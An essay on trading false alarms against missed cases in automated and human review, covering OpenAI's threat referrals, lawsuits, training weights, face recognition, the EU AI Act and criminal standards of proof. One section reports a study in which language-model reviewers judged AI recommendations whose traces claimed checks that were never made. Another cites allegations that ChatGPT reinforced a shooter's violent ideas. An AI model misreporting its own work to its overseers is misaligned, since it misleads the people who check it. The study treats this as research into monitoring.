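A company that sees worrying messages can take milder steps than calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes several that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also give teenagers fewer practical details about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests they mean harm, and will give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks.

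Weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives supports setting a separate threshold of evidence for each action. A teenager asking about locks for a school project loses little if ChatGPT gives her a vague answer, so OpenAI can refuse to give details on very weak evidence. It needs much stronger evidence to send the police to her home.

Milder steps can have drawbacks too. If the company ends a conversation, the user may open another account or switch to a different chatbot. The company then loses track of someone it was worried about, as it did after the ban in June 2025, and the user misses a conversation that might have steered her towards help.

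### More than 200 referrals

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company can check the number.

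The count therefore gives neither error rate, because it leaves out both what the police found and the attackers OpenAI never referred. With two hundred referrals, the company could have found nearly every serious case or very few.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of success. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

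His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Depending on whether the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in custody for nearly two months. The case is also a poor illustration of the quarterly figure. If he was in custody for the 54 days before 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began.

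Even a full set of police reports would leave some referrals hard to classify. Making threats can itself be a crime, so a referral can be justified even if no attack would have followed. When the police intervene, nobody learns whether the person would have carried out the threat. OpenAI could still publish how many referrals the police considered worth pursuing and how many they dismissed after a first check.

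Misses are easier to find in one respect, because a serious attack usually makes the news. The Southport Inquiry, set up in Britain after a man murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024, has examined a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers used AI tools, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The list covers eleven AI models, so only some of the cases involve OpenAI's products. For each attacker who used ChatGPT, OpenAI could check whether its system had flagged the account and, if so, why staff had made no referral. This would separate the misses caused by the detector from those caused by people's decisions.

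OpenAI publishes more about its work against child sexual abuse material. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. In November the company released an image classifier that, in early tests, flagged 48 per cent fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Its flags were therefore about twice as likely to be right. Accuracy is harder to measure for threats, because a reviewer can see what an image shows but has to guess what a person will do.

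OpenAI may release more figures on threats in early 2027, when it plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports. Rijo notes that OpenAI has promised "relevant data" without specifying what data it will include.

### Privacy and wrongful reports

The Canadian ministers, the victims' families and British Columbia all want OpenAI to tell the police more often. One argument for restraint is that even a tiny rate of false alarms could send the police to many people who pose no threat. O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, most of them responsibly. They write thrillers, argue about the news and confide things they would tell nobody else.

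A lower threshold for reporting could also cause some misses, because people who fear being reported may keep quiet. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts might ask a chatbot for help, and a good answer could lead him to a doctor. If he expects a visit from the police, he may write nothing. He then gets no help, and the company has nothing to flag. It is hard to say how many cases would be missed this way.

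OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument in cases of suicide. In 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. When only the user is at risk, the person who loses privacy is also the person the report is meant to protect. That isn't true when the danger is to other people, who have no say in how much risk the company accepts on their behalf. The two kinds of case can be hard to tell apart, because people who plan a massacre, as Van Rootselaar may have done, sometimes also intend to die.

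British Columbia argues that privacy did not prevent OpenAI from contacting the authorities in this case. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the European Union already allowed it in June 2025 to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI could therefore have made a report under its own rules, though how often it should do so remains an open question.

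As with pretrial release, the public is more likely to hear about a missed threat than a mistaken report. The victims' families can sue, while a person whom the company reports by mistake may never find out why the police came. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its April account of the process described no way to appeal a referral to the police.

Solomon acknowledged both concerns in his response to O'Leary's letter. He wanted to know how staff make decisions, apply the thresholds and balance privacy against public safety, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. He also said the company had not yet given a detailed plan for carrying out its promises.

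### The lawsuits and Canadian law

In early September 2026, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school district filed their own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September.

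They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and of selling a defective product. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, they want money for a new school and a court order to prevent a similar tragedy. They also want the shooter's conversations. The province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas and that OpenAI instructed it, in its guidelines, to "assume best intentions" about users. If so, OpenAI built a preference for avoiding false alarms into the chatbot's replies as well as the referral policy.

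No court had ruled on these allegations when the province sued. OpenAI had not answered the complaint by late September, though Tom's Hardware expected it might argue that California was the wrong place for the case. A spokesperson called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said the company remained committed to working with governments and the police. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

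Canadian law had still not settled the question by then. The Logic reported that after the February meeting, federal ministers threatened to impose changes through two new bills on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not act quickly. Solomon told BetaKit that requiring companies to report threats would fit his preference for light regulation. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, still complained that the law had not kept up with AI. She had asked federal officials to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

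If Parliament created a duty to report, it could set how serious a threat has to be and protect users whose conversations fall short of that. Criminal liability would instead leave the threshold to the company but greatly increase the penalty for a miss. If the law punished misses but not needless reports, a cautious company would refer almost anything doubtful. In the invented example, the wider threshold already gives the police nearly five times as many reports to check, leaving them less time for the few that concern a real attacker.

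## Where a preference between the errors can be built in

Criminal liability for missed threats would favour false alarms as a side effect, but a service can also favour one error on purpose. Engineers can do this when they train the machine, managers by setting the threshold or the reviewer's instructions, designers by choosing what the reviewer sees, and auditors by choosing which cases to check afterwards. These methods vary in effectiveness, and some are much easier for outsiders to notice.

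### Training the machine

To train a machine on past cases, engineers have it predict an answer for each one, calculate a penalty for how wrong the prediction was, and adjust the machine to reduce the penalties. If they think a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they often multiply the penalties on positive cases by 99. They hope the machine will then learn what matters most to its users.

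Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this with a simpler method. They trained some models with the 99-to-1 weights and others without weights, and then applied the weights to the second group's predictions. If an unweighted model puts the probability that a case is real at q, the adjusted prediction is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A case with a 1 per cent chance of being real gets an adjusted prediction of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99), or 50 per cent. Flagging cases with an adjusted prediction above 50 per cent therefore means flagging every case with more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. The cost rule gives the same threshold, 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent.

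The models learned either to find diseases in chest X-rays or to name the object in small everyday photographs. Each test favoured one disease or object over all the others, and the researchers repeated the training five times. The table shows how much better the neutrally trained models did on average after the researchers adjusted the models' predictions. Weighted loss is the penalty on the predicted probabilities, and the last column scores the final answers, with the favoured class counting 99 times as much as any other.

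| Favoured class | Fall in weighted loss | Gain in the value of the final answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | None |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 1.4% | None |
| Cats | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 15.4% | 0.9% |

On average, neutral training never did worse than weighted training, even on the measure the weighted models were trained on. For pneumonia, the worst of the five neutral runs gave final answers as good as those from the best weighted run. But the gains in the final answers were small, and the penalty for cats, which fell by 27 per cent, was already tiny.

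Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two jobs that the machine does at once: learning how likely each case is to be real, and choosing an answer. The weights improve the choice but weaken the reward for learning. With 99-to-1 weights, the best prediction is 99 per cent for a case with a 50 per cent chance of being pneumonia, and 99.7 per cent for a case with an 80 per cent chance. Because the two predictions are almost the same, training hardly rewards the machine for learning to tell the cases apart. If only the real cases counted, the machine could answer "pneumonia" every time without learning anything about how the cases differ.

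This doesn't happen at extreme probabilities, where the weights strengthen the reward, so weighted training might still suit a task where the early learning is very easy. The experiments also used only one ratio for the favoured classes, and milder weights may do less damage. Elkan, whose version of the cost rule appeared earlier, guessed in 2001 that including costs in the training would make little difference.

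These findings are a good reason to add the preference after training, but not to leave it out. The neutral models did considerably worse than the weighted ones when nobody adjusted their predictions. Adding the preference after training is also more practical. Anyone can read a threshold and change it in a minute, whereas most managers can't see the weights used in training, and changing those means training the model again.

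Training weights can also lead a service to count its preference twice. A manager who doesn't know about them may take the machine's inflated score for a real probability and, following the cost rule, set the threshold at 1 per cent. The service would then flag every case with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

### Setting the threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it also changes how hard the reviewer's job is. In face recognition, for example, the software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above the threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a miss is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

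Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, tested whether people could spot the false matches of four commercial face recognition algorithms. They looked at thresholds at which an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. Within each range of thresholds, they chose the pairs of strangers that each algorithm rated most alike. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person.

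The volunteers missed 8.5 per cent of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21 per cent at the strictest. A strict threshold removes strangers who look only a little alike, so the remaining false matches are between people who look very alike. Mammogram arbitrators have a similar problem, because they mainly see cases on which two readers disagreed.

The strict setting still lets through far fewer false matches, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. In ten million comparisons of different people, a threshold that wrongly matches one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5 per cent of them would pass about 850. A threshold that wrongly matches one in 100,000 produces 100, and reviewers who miss 21 per cent would pass 21. A designer who assumed that reviewers would miss 8.5 per cent at both settings would have predicted eight or nine.

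The volunteers also accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. These were the least alike of the true pairs, and since most of the pairs showed different people, the volunteers may have leaned towards answering "different". Staff at a border gate, where nearly every traveller is genuine, would probably lean the other way and catch fewer impostors. They would also know that the algorithm had declared a match, which the volunteers did not. So 80 per cent may be too high an estimate for untrained staff, although trained examiners would probably do better.

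The choice of algorithm also matters. All four were about equally accurate, but at the strictest setting the volunteers failed to spot nearly twice as many of the false matches from some algorithms as from others. An agency could therefore test its staff on each product's false matches before buying one.

Reviewers who see only the matches the software proposes can't correct its false negatives. If the software fails to connect a man at the gate with his watchlist photograph, the reviewers never see the pair. With the clear, passport-style photographs in this study, the algorithms missed at most 1 per cent of true matches at any setting, but poor cameras would raise that rate. An agency that fears these misses most has to loosen the threshold and pay for more reviewing, because telling reviewers to be vigilant won't help.

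### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer's threshold can shift even when the machine's does not. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers' thresholds shifted with the amount of explanation accompanying a piece of work. All five reviewers were language models. The result matters because organisations increasingly have one AI check another's work, but it is only a hint about human reviewers.

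In each task, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The reviewing model saw a set of customer reviews and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the set always included the review that proved it. The models were looking for flawed recommendations, so a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one.

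The researchers varied the trace, the assistant's account of the steps it claimed to have taken. Some recommendations had no trace, and some had a short one. Others had a detailed trace in which the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement. In the most elaborate trace, it also claimed to have gone back to verify the requirement that the flawed recommendations broke.

The detailed trace made these models more likely to reject work, whether sound or flawed. Misses fell from 1.4 per cent without a trace to zero, while false alarms rose from 39 to 60 per cent. The models were about as good as before at telling sound work from flawed work, but they applied a higher threshold for accepting it.

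Chen and colleagues work out what this means for 1,000 items, half of them flawed:

| | No trace | Detailed trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses among 500 flawed items | 7 | 0 |
| False alarms among 500 sound items | 195 | 300 |
| Total harm if both errors are equally bad | 202 | 300 |

The detailed trace prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 items were flawed, the trace would prevent 0.14 misses on average and add about 208 false alarms, so a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad. The threshold is also uncertain, because the miss rate of 1.4 per cent represents only about four misses in 285 judgments.

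The rise came mainly from the three models whose weights anyone can download, made by MiniMax, Google and Alibaba. The Alibaba model's false alarm rate went from 58 per cent with no trace to 96 per cent with the most elaborate one. The rates for the two Anthropic models went from 22 to 30 per cent and from 26 to 37 per cent. A company that chooses a model to check its AI's work is therefore also choosing a balance between the errors, perhaps without knowing it. The company also could not rely on the model's stated confidence to filter out the false alarms. The Alibaba model's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

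Much of the suspicion arose because the customer reviews in these tests did not say which restaurant they were about, so the models often could not connect a complaint with a recommendation. Adding the restaurant's name to each review reduced false alarms under the most elaborate trace by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three susceptible models, but false alarms still rose as the trace got longer. Because the evidence of a flaw was always visible, the study can't show whether a confident trace would help conceal a flaw that takes effort to find.

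For people, the timing of the display can matter too, as the experiments with computer marks on mammograms suggested.

### What the reviewer has to do

A manager can favour one error over the other by setting a rule about overrides, as Allegheny County did when it required a supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score. She can also decide how much of the work to leave to the machine, which also changes how much harm each error does.

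*MULTI-CASE* (Fischer, Metz and colleagues, 2024) describes the development of a prototype that helps investigators search through documents, recordings and networks of contacts. The investigators wanted fewer misses from tools they would use interactively and fewer false positives from tools that would act automatically. A retired police commander explained that an analyst can check a false positive by hand, but never sees what the tool has missed. An ethics adviser pointed out that innocent people would consider false positives worse than misses.

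The evidence is thin because it comes from one three-hour session with eleven experts, and Fischer and colleagues attribute the preference for fewer misses to only three of them. But the preference agrees with the cost rule. A false alarm does little harm if an investigator looks at it and moves on, but a great deal if it leads straight to an accusation. Michigan's fraud system did the more harmful thing and acted automatically on flags that were mostly wrong. The preference also makes sense only if investigators have time to check the extra flags. Otherwise, the flags go unread or get through without a proper check.

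*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a method for deciding which cases people should see and what the AI should tell them about those cases. It requires an AI with calibrated probabilities and a measurement of how often people are right when shown each probability. If the AI gives a statement an 80 per cent chance of being true, calling it true will be right 80 per cent of the time. The AI should decide such cases alone if people who see that estimate are right less than 80 per cent of the time, and people should decide them if they are right more often.

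The researchers tried this on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements as true or false, with an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the AI was at 50 per cent, and so no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When its estimate was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it. These measurements gave a prediction for each way of dividing the work:

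| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.1% |

In a second stage with new participants, the researchers tested five arrangements, including all of these except leaving everything to the AI. The result for each was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the estimate on the hard ones added almost nothing. People went wrong on the easy cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much.

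The same measurements show how much the AI should reveal. People were right about 73 per cent of the time when it gave them an estimate of 24 per cent, and 79 per cent of the time when the estimate was 81 per cent. If the AI had combined two such groups and given an estimate of about 52 per cent for both, people would have been right only a little over 62 per cent of the time. So it was best to show the exact figure, even though people spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. In a job where people slackened off more than this, hiding some of the estimates might be better. A display with three levels, like a traffic light, did almost as well as exact figures.

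This version of the method maximises accuracy, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can choose another goal, and weighting the errors unequally would change which cases go to people. If a false alarm has a harm of 1 and a miss has a harm of 9, a case with a 40 per cent chance of being real is no longer hard, because flagging it has an expected harm of 0.6, compared with 3.6 for leaving it alone. The hard cases are now those near 10 per cent, where both choices have an expected harm of 0.9, and a person with some extra information would probably help most there. The designer would also need to measure people's misses and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure combines them.

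The best division of work changes as the machines improve. When the researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in 2026, the best division still sent some statements to people, but the expected gain over full automation was negligible. But the participants were ordinary people checking facts from Wikipedia, and they had little information that the AI lacked. A radiologist with earlier scans or a call worker who has just spoken to a frightened neighbour is more likely to know something the AI doesn't.

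### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Judging any of these choices requires an estimate of both errors, but normal work usually reveals only one. When the misses stay hidden, the direct way to estimate them is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

Misses are hard to find by auditing because they are rare. In the example of 10,000 cases, the machine left 9,415 unflagged, and 10 of those were misses. An auditor who checked 500 of the unflagged cases at random would have a 58 per cent chance of finding no misses. She couldn't then conclude that the machine missed almost nothing, because that result is compatible with up to about 56 misses among the 9,415.

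She can do better by checking more of the cases just below the threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the 500 unflagged cases with the highest scores would contain 5 of the 10 misses. If she checks 250 of those 500 and 250 of the other 8,915, she should find two or three misses in the first group. Each counts as two in her estimate because she checked half the group, while a miss in the second group would count as about 36. The second sample will usually find no misses, but without it she would never learn about a kind of case that the machine always scores low.

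An audit does some harm, because nearly everyone in the sample turns out to have nothing wrong. A phone call to check a benefit claim is a small imposition, but a visit to ask a family about child abuse is a much larger one, and no doctor would take biopsies from healthy women to test a mammogram reader. In pretrial release, the hidden error is needless detention, so to find such errors a court would have to release some people it would otherwise have detained. That might be acceptable for defendants who barely meet the threshold for detention, but hardly for the most dangerous.

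Planted test cases avoid part of this problem. A manager adds cases with known answers to a reviewer's normal work and counts the reviewer's mistakes. The researchers who slipped known cancers into a mammography clinic's workload used this method. The planted cases must include both real cases that the machine missed and its false alarms to measure both errors. If the machine had correctly flagged every planted case, a reviewer who always agreed with it would get a perfect score.

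Fifty planted cases give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. If she misses 10 of them, her true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 per cent. Planted cases are also based on known kinds of error, so they can't reveal new ones. Planting many cases that contain what she is looking for makes it seem more common, and people search better when they expect to find something. The test may therefore underestimate her usual miss rate, though it is a benefit if it keeps her alert for the rest of the day. The service also has to remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

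### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

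Those duties do not apply yet, because the European Union changed the timetable in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The first group would probably include a welfare model like Amsterdam's, and the second includes most mammography software.

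Article 14 sets no general preference between false alarms and misses. Automation bias can cause either one, so a reviewer can't tell from a warning about it which error to watch for. An agency could comply with the article while leaning heavily towards either error.

One paragraph of the law leans towards fewer false alarms. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In the face recognition study, volunteers passed 21 per cent of false matches and 67 per cent of true ones. At those rates, two reviewers judging independently would both pass only about 4 per cent of false matches, but also only 45 per cent of true ones. The real effect would be smaller, because trained staff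 should do better on both counts and two people will often be fooled by the same pair of faces. Even so, every extra person who has to agree removes some false matches and some true ones.

The strongest criticism of such laws comes from Ben Green, who also ran the laboratory study of risk scores with Yiling Chen. His *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, including the draft AI Act. He argues that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms as these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

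Defenders of human oversight want to combine an algorithm's consistency with a person's ability to respond to unusual circumstances. They also think that having a person make decisions that could change someone's life is a matter of dignity and fair procedure. This second argument doesn't depend on error rates, so evidence that people are poor checkers can't refute it, though a reviewer who approves everything in a few seconds offers little dignity.

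The cases described so far give each side some support on the practical question. Allegheny County's call workers made up for most of the scores that were too low, while the physicians in the ultrasound study accepted most of the AI's errors. A law that only requires a person to be present can't guarantee any particular improvement.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why it needs one, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public should have to review and approve the case. He does not want governments to ban algorithms or give up human oversight. The approval process would be slow, and for some tools the evidence can come only from a trial in real conditions, like the one that led Amsterdam to abandon its model. Planted cases and audits could supply much of that evidence during a pilot. The agency should report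 misses and false alarms separately, so that the people who approve the system can see which error it favours.

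## Arguments for preferring missed cases or false alarms in public decisions

Whether an agency should prefer missed cases or false alarms is a moral and political question that people disagreed about long before machines helped them decide. Criminal lawyers traditionally accept more missed cases to avoid false alarms, while safety engineers usually do the opposite. Many economists would rather compare the harms of the two errors in each kind of case.

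### Blackstone's ratio

In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". In a criminal court, a false alarm is the conviction of an innocent person and a miss is the acquittal of a guilty one. The idea is older than Blackstone, and nobody insists on a ratio of exactly ten to one, as Joel Johnson explains in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*. In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Epps (2016) defines the general principle as a rule that courts should try to convict as few innocent people as possible, even if they then acquit more guilty people and make more errors overall.

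Two legal rules put this into practice. The presumption of innocence places the burden of proof on the prosecution, and the standard of proof requires it to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the ten means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cost rule gives a threshold of 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91 per cent. That is close to the figure of roughly 90 per cent that writers often use for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

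If the ten-to-one ratio means that ten guilty people should be acquitted for each innocent person convicted, no threshold of proof can guarantee it. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people and convicts anyone who is more than 91 per cent likely to be guilty. If 900 of them are 98 per cent likely to be guilty and the other 100 are 80 per cent likely, the court convicts 18 innocent people and acquits 80 guilty ones, a ratio of about four to one. If the groups are instead 700 and 300, it convicts 14 innocent people and acquits 240 guilty ones, a ratio of about 17 to one.

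The most common defence of the principle is that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal. A deeper defence concerns who does the wrong. When a court convicts an innocent man, the state itself locks him up and publicly condemns him. If it acquits a guilty man who then attacks someone, the state has failed to prevent a wrong, but the attacker commits it. On this view, the state may not use an innocent person's punishment to make others safer, even if that would reduce the total harm. Laura Appleman, a law professor whom Epps answers, stresses that a criminal case sets the accused against the state, and that only a criminal conviction can take away liberty, privacy and sometimes life. Alec Walen's *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015) defends a high standard of proof on retributive grounds, which concern what people deserve.

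Severe punishments give less reason than they seem to for preferring wrongful acquittals over wrongful convictions. Epps cites Louis Kaplow, another law professor, who points out that heavy penalties go with serious crimes, and that wrongly freeing a serious offender also does more harm. If both harms grow in the same proportion, the threshold for conviction stays the same. Epps's earlier article, *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), adds that the preference for wrongful acquittals became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. Courts can now choose between punishing a few people harshly and more people leniently. But someone who thinks punishing the innocent is wrong in itself will not accept more wrongful convictions in exchange for lighter sentences.

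*Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that only a minority of potential jurors in the United States agree with Blackstone that false convictions are worse than false acquittals, and that a sizeable minority think the opposite. Those who reject his view are more willing to accept the prosecution's evidence and to convict. The article recommends protections for defendants that work even if jurors ignore their instructions about reasonable doubt.

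### The victims of freed offenders

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the traditional view overlooked the people whom wrongly freed offenders later harm. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Laudan (2018) estimates that a guilty repeat offender who escapes conviction commits about 1.2 serious crimes in the three years he would otherwise have spent in prison. For a first offender, his estimate is 0.4. He counts 2.2 harms from convicting an innocent person, one to that person and 1.2 from the real culprit, who is still free.

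Laudan then applies the cost rule, which gives the first two rows of this table. The other two rows change his assumptions.

| Defendant and assumption | Harm from convicting an innocent person | Harm from acquitting a guilty one | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat offender, Laudan's figures | 2.2 | 1.2 | 65% |
| First offender, Laudan's figures | 2.2 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Repeat offender, leaving out the real culprit's crimes | 1 | 1.2 | 45% |
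| Repeat offender, if wrongful punishment is as bad as ten crimes | 11.2 | 1.2 | 90% |

He proposes keeping reasonable doubt for first offenders and using a standard of about 70 per cent for repeat offenders. He accepts that courts would then convict more innocent people. He points out that a 70 per cent threshold still reflects the view that a false conviction is the worse error, as does any threshold well above 50 per cent.

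The third row shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. If the defendant is innocent, the real culprit is free whether the court convicts or acquits, unless an acquittal makes the police look for him again. If the calculation leaves out the crimes he commits while free, courts following the formula would convict repeat offenders who are probably innocent. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that years of wrongful imprisonment are worse than one average crime. If they are ten times as bad, the threshold returns to about where it is now.

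The national totals also favour Laudan only if one accepts his way of counting. Rutgers' *The Law's Flaws*, a review of Laudan's 2016 book of that name, gives his estimates that violent offenders who escape punishment in a single year in the United States go on to commit 112,000 violent felonies, while false convictions harm 24,000 people, including the victims of the real culprits. Nobody can observe how many freed defendants were guilty, so Laudan had to infer it. His *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent, the Frequency of False Acquittals* (2015) uses verdicts from Scotland, where juries could acquit with either "not guilty" or "not proven". In 2005 and 2006, 71 per cent of defendants acquitted of homicide got "not proven", which he took to mean that the jurors thought they were probably guilty. His 2018 article puts the share of "not proven" verdicts among acquittals in later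 years at only 15 per cent. Jurors did not give reasons, so we can only guess what they meant by "not proven".

Findley (2018) replies in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System* that Laudan's error rates are little more than guesswork, and that his calculations give a shove in a bar the same weight as a murder. The calculations also leave out the effects of imprisonment on prisoners' children and neighbourhoods, and the possibility that prison makes some people more likely to reoffend.

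Findley doubts that the standard of proof is responsible for most of the guilty people who go free. In Laudan's figures for violent crime in 2008, prosecutors charged 542,000 people, dropped the charges against 179,000 and obtained guilty pleas from 333,000. That left about 30,000 for trial, and a new jury instruction would directly affect only their cases. Laudan assumes that prosecutors drop many cases because they can't meet the high standard. Findley answers that they often offer a very light sentence instead, which can persuade even an innocent person to plead guilty. *Laudan's Error* (2020), a later critique, argues that Laudan contradicts himself, because he says reasonable doubt measures only the jurors' confidence but also blames it for demanding too much evidence.

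Epps instead criticises Blackstone's principle for what it may do to innocent people. If courts convict fewer offenders, legislators may try to deter crime with longer sentences, which innocent people who are convicted will also serve. If crime rose, there would also be more trials. Suppose courts convict 10,000 people a year, 3 per cent of them wrongly, and a stricter standard cuts that share to 2.5 per cent. If crime then rose enough that convictions reached 13,000 a year, the number of innocent people convicted would rise from 300 to 325.

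That would take a very large rise in crime, and Epps has no evidence that it would happen. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur replied that, according to research on happiness, being convicted at all affects people much more than the length of the sentence. If so, the benefit of sparing some innocent people a conviction probably outweighs the harm of longer sentences for others. Johnson argued that many of the pressures Epps describes would exist under any standard of proof. Epps conceded in 2016 that his analysis had been one-sided and that it was too early to change the law. He still holds that a juror's feelings about one defendant are a poor guide for designing a whole system, and his critics have not really refuted that.

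### Precaution and fail-safe design

In fail-safe design, engineers prefer false alarms to missed cases. For example, they wire railway tracks so that a broken circuit makes the signal show "stop", as if a train were in the way. Such a stop is a false alarm, but the train can start again, whereas nobody can undo a collision.

The precautionary principle favours false alarms over missed cases in public policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection. The best argument for this is that a government can reverse a false alarm as it learns more. It can lift a restriction on a chemical if research later shows that the chemical is safe, but if it waits for proof of harm and the chemical destroys a fishery, the proof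 comes too late. So it may be worth favouring the error that keeps the choice open, even if the two errors look equally likely and equally harmful today.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle, that precautions carry risks too. A government that refuses to build nuclear power stations may burn more coal, and one that holds back a new medicine leaves people ill. A government that had to avoid everything that might do serious harm could neither build the power station nor refuse to build it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

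He accepts narrower versions of it for catastrophes and for irreversible harm. This answers much of the objection, since few precautions could cause a catastrophe. But officials have to consider what they could reverse after either error, because they can't give back the months that a defendant spent in jail or that a child spent away from her parents.

Fail-safe design also needs a safe state to return to. A train has one because it can stop, but a child protection agency often doesn't, since either leaving a child at home or removing her can do lasting harm.

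### Weighing the costs

Under the cost rule, the preferred error depends on how much harm each error does in a given setting, so the rule can favour misses in a murder trial and false alarms on the railway. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give the example of food stamps. Refusing a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't, so an imperfect system should lean towards giving them. The effort of preventing each error also matters. If both errors do equal harm but one is easier to prevent, an agency should prevent more of that one.

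Many people doubt that anyone can measure harms as different as burglary and wrongful imprisonment on one scale. Defenders of the cost rule reply that every threshold implies a ratio between the harms. A court that convicts when guilt is at least 91 per cent likely acts as if a false conviction were ten times as bad as a false acquittal, whether or not the judge would say so. This is a good reason to state the ratio openly, but it doesn't show which ratio is right. Findley rejects translating reasonable doubt into numbers because he thinks jurors don't work with probabilities. In his view, reasonable doubt expresses how sure the state must be before it punishes someone.

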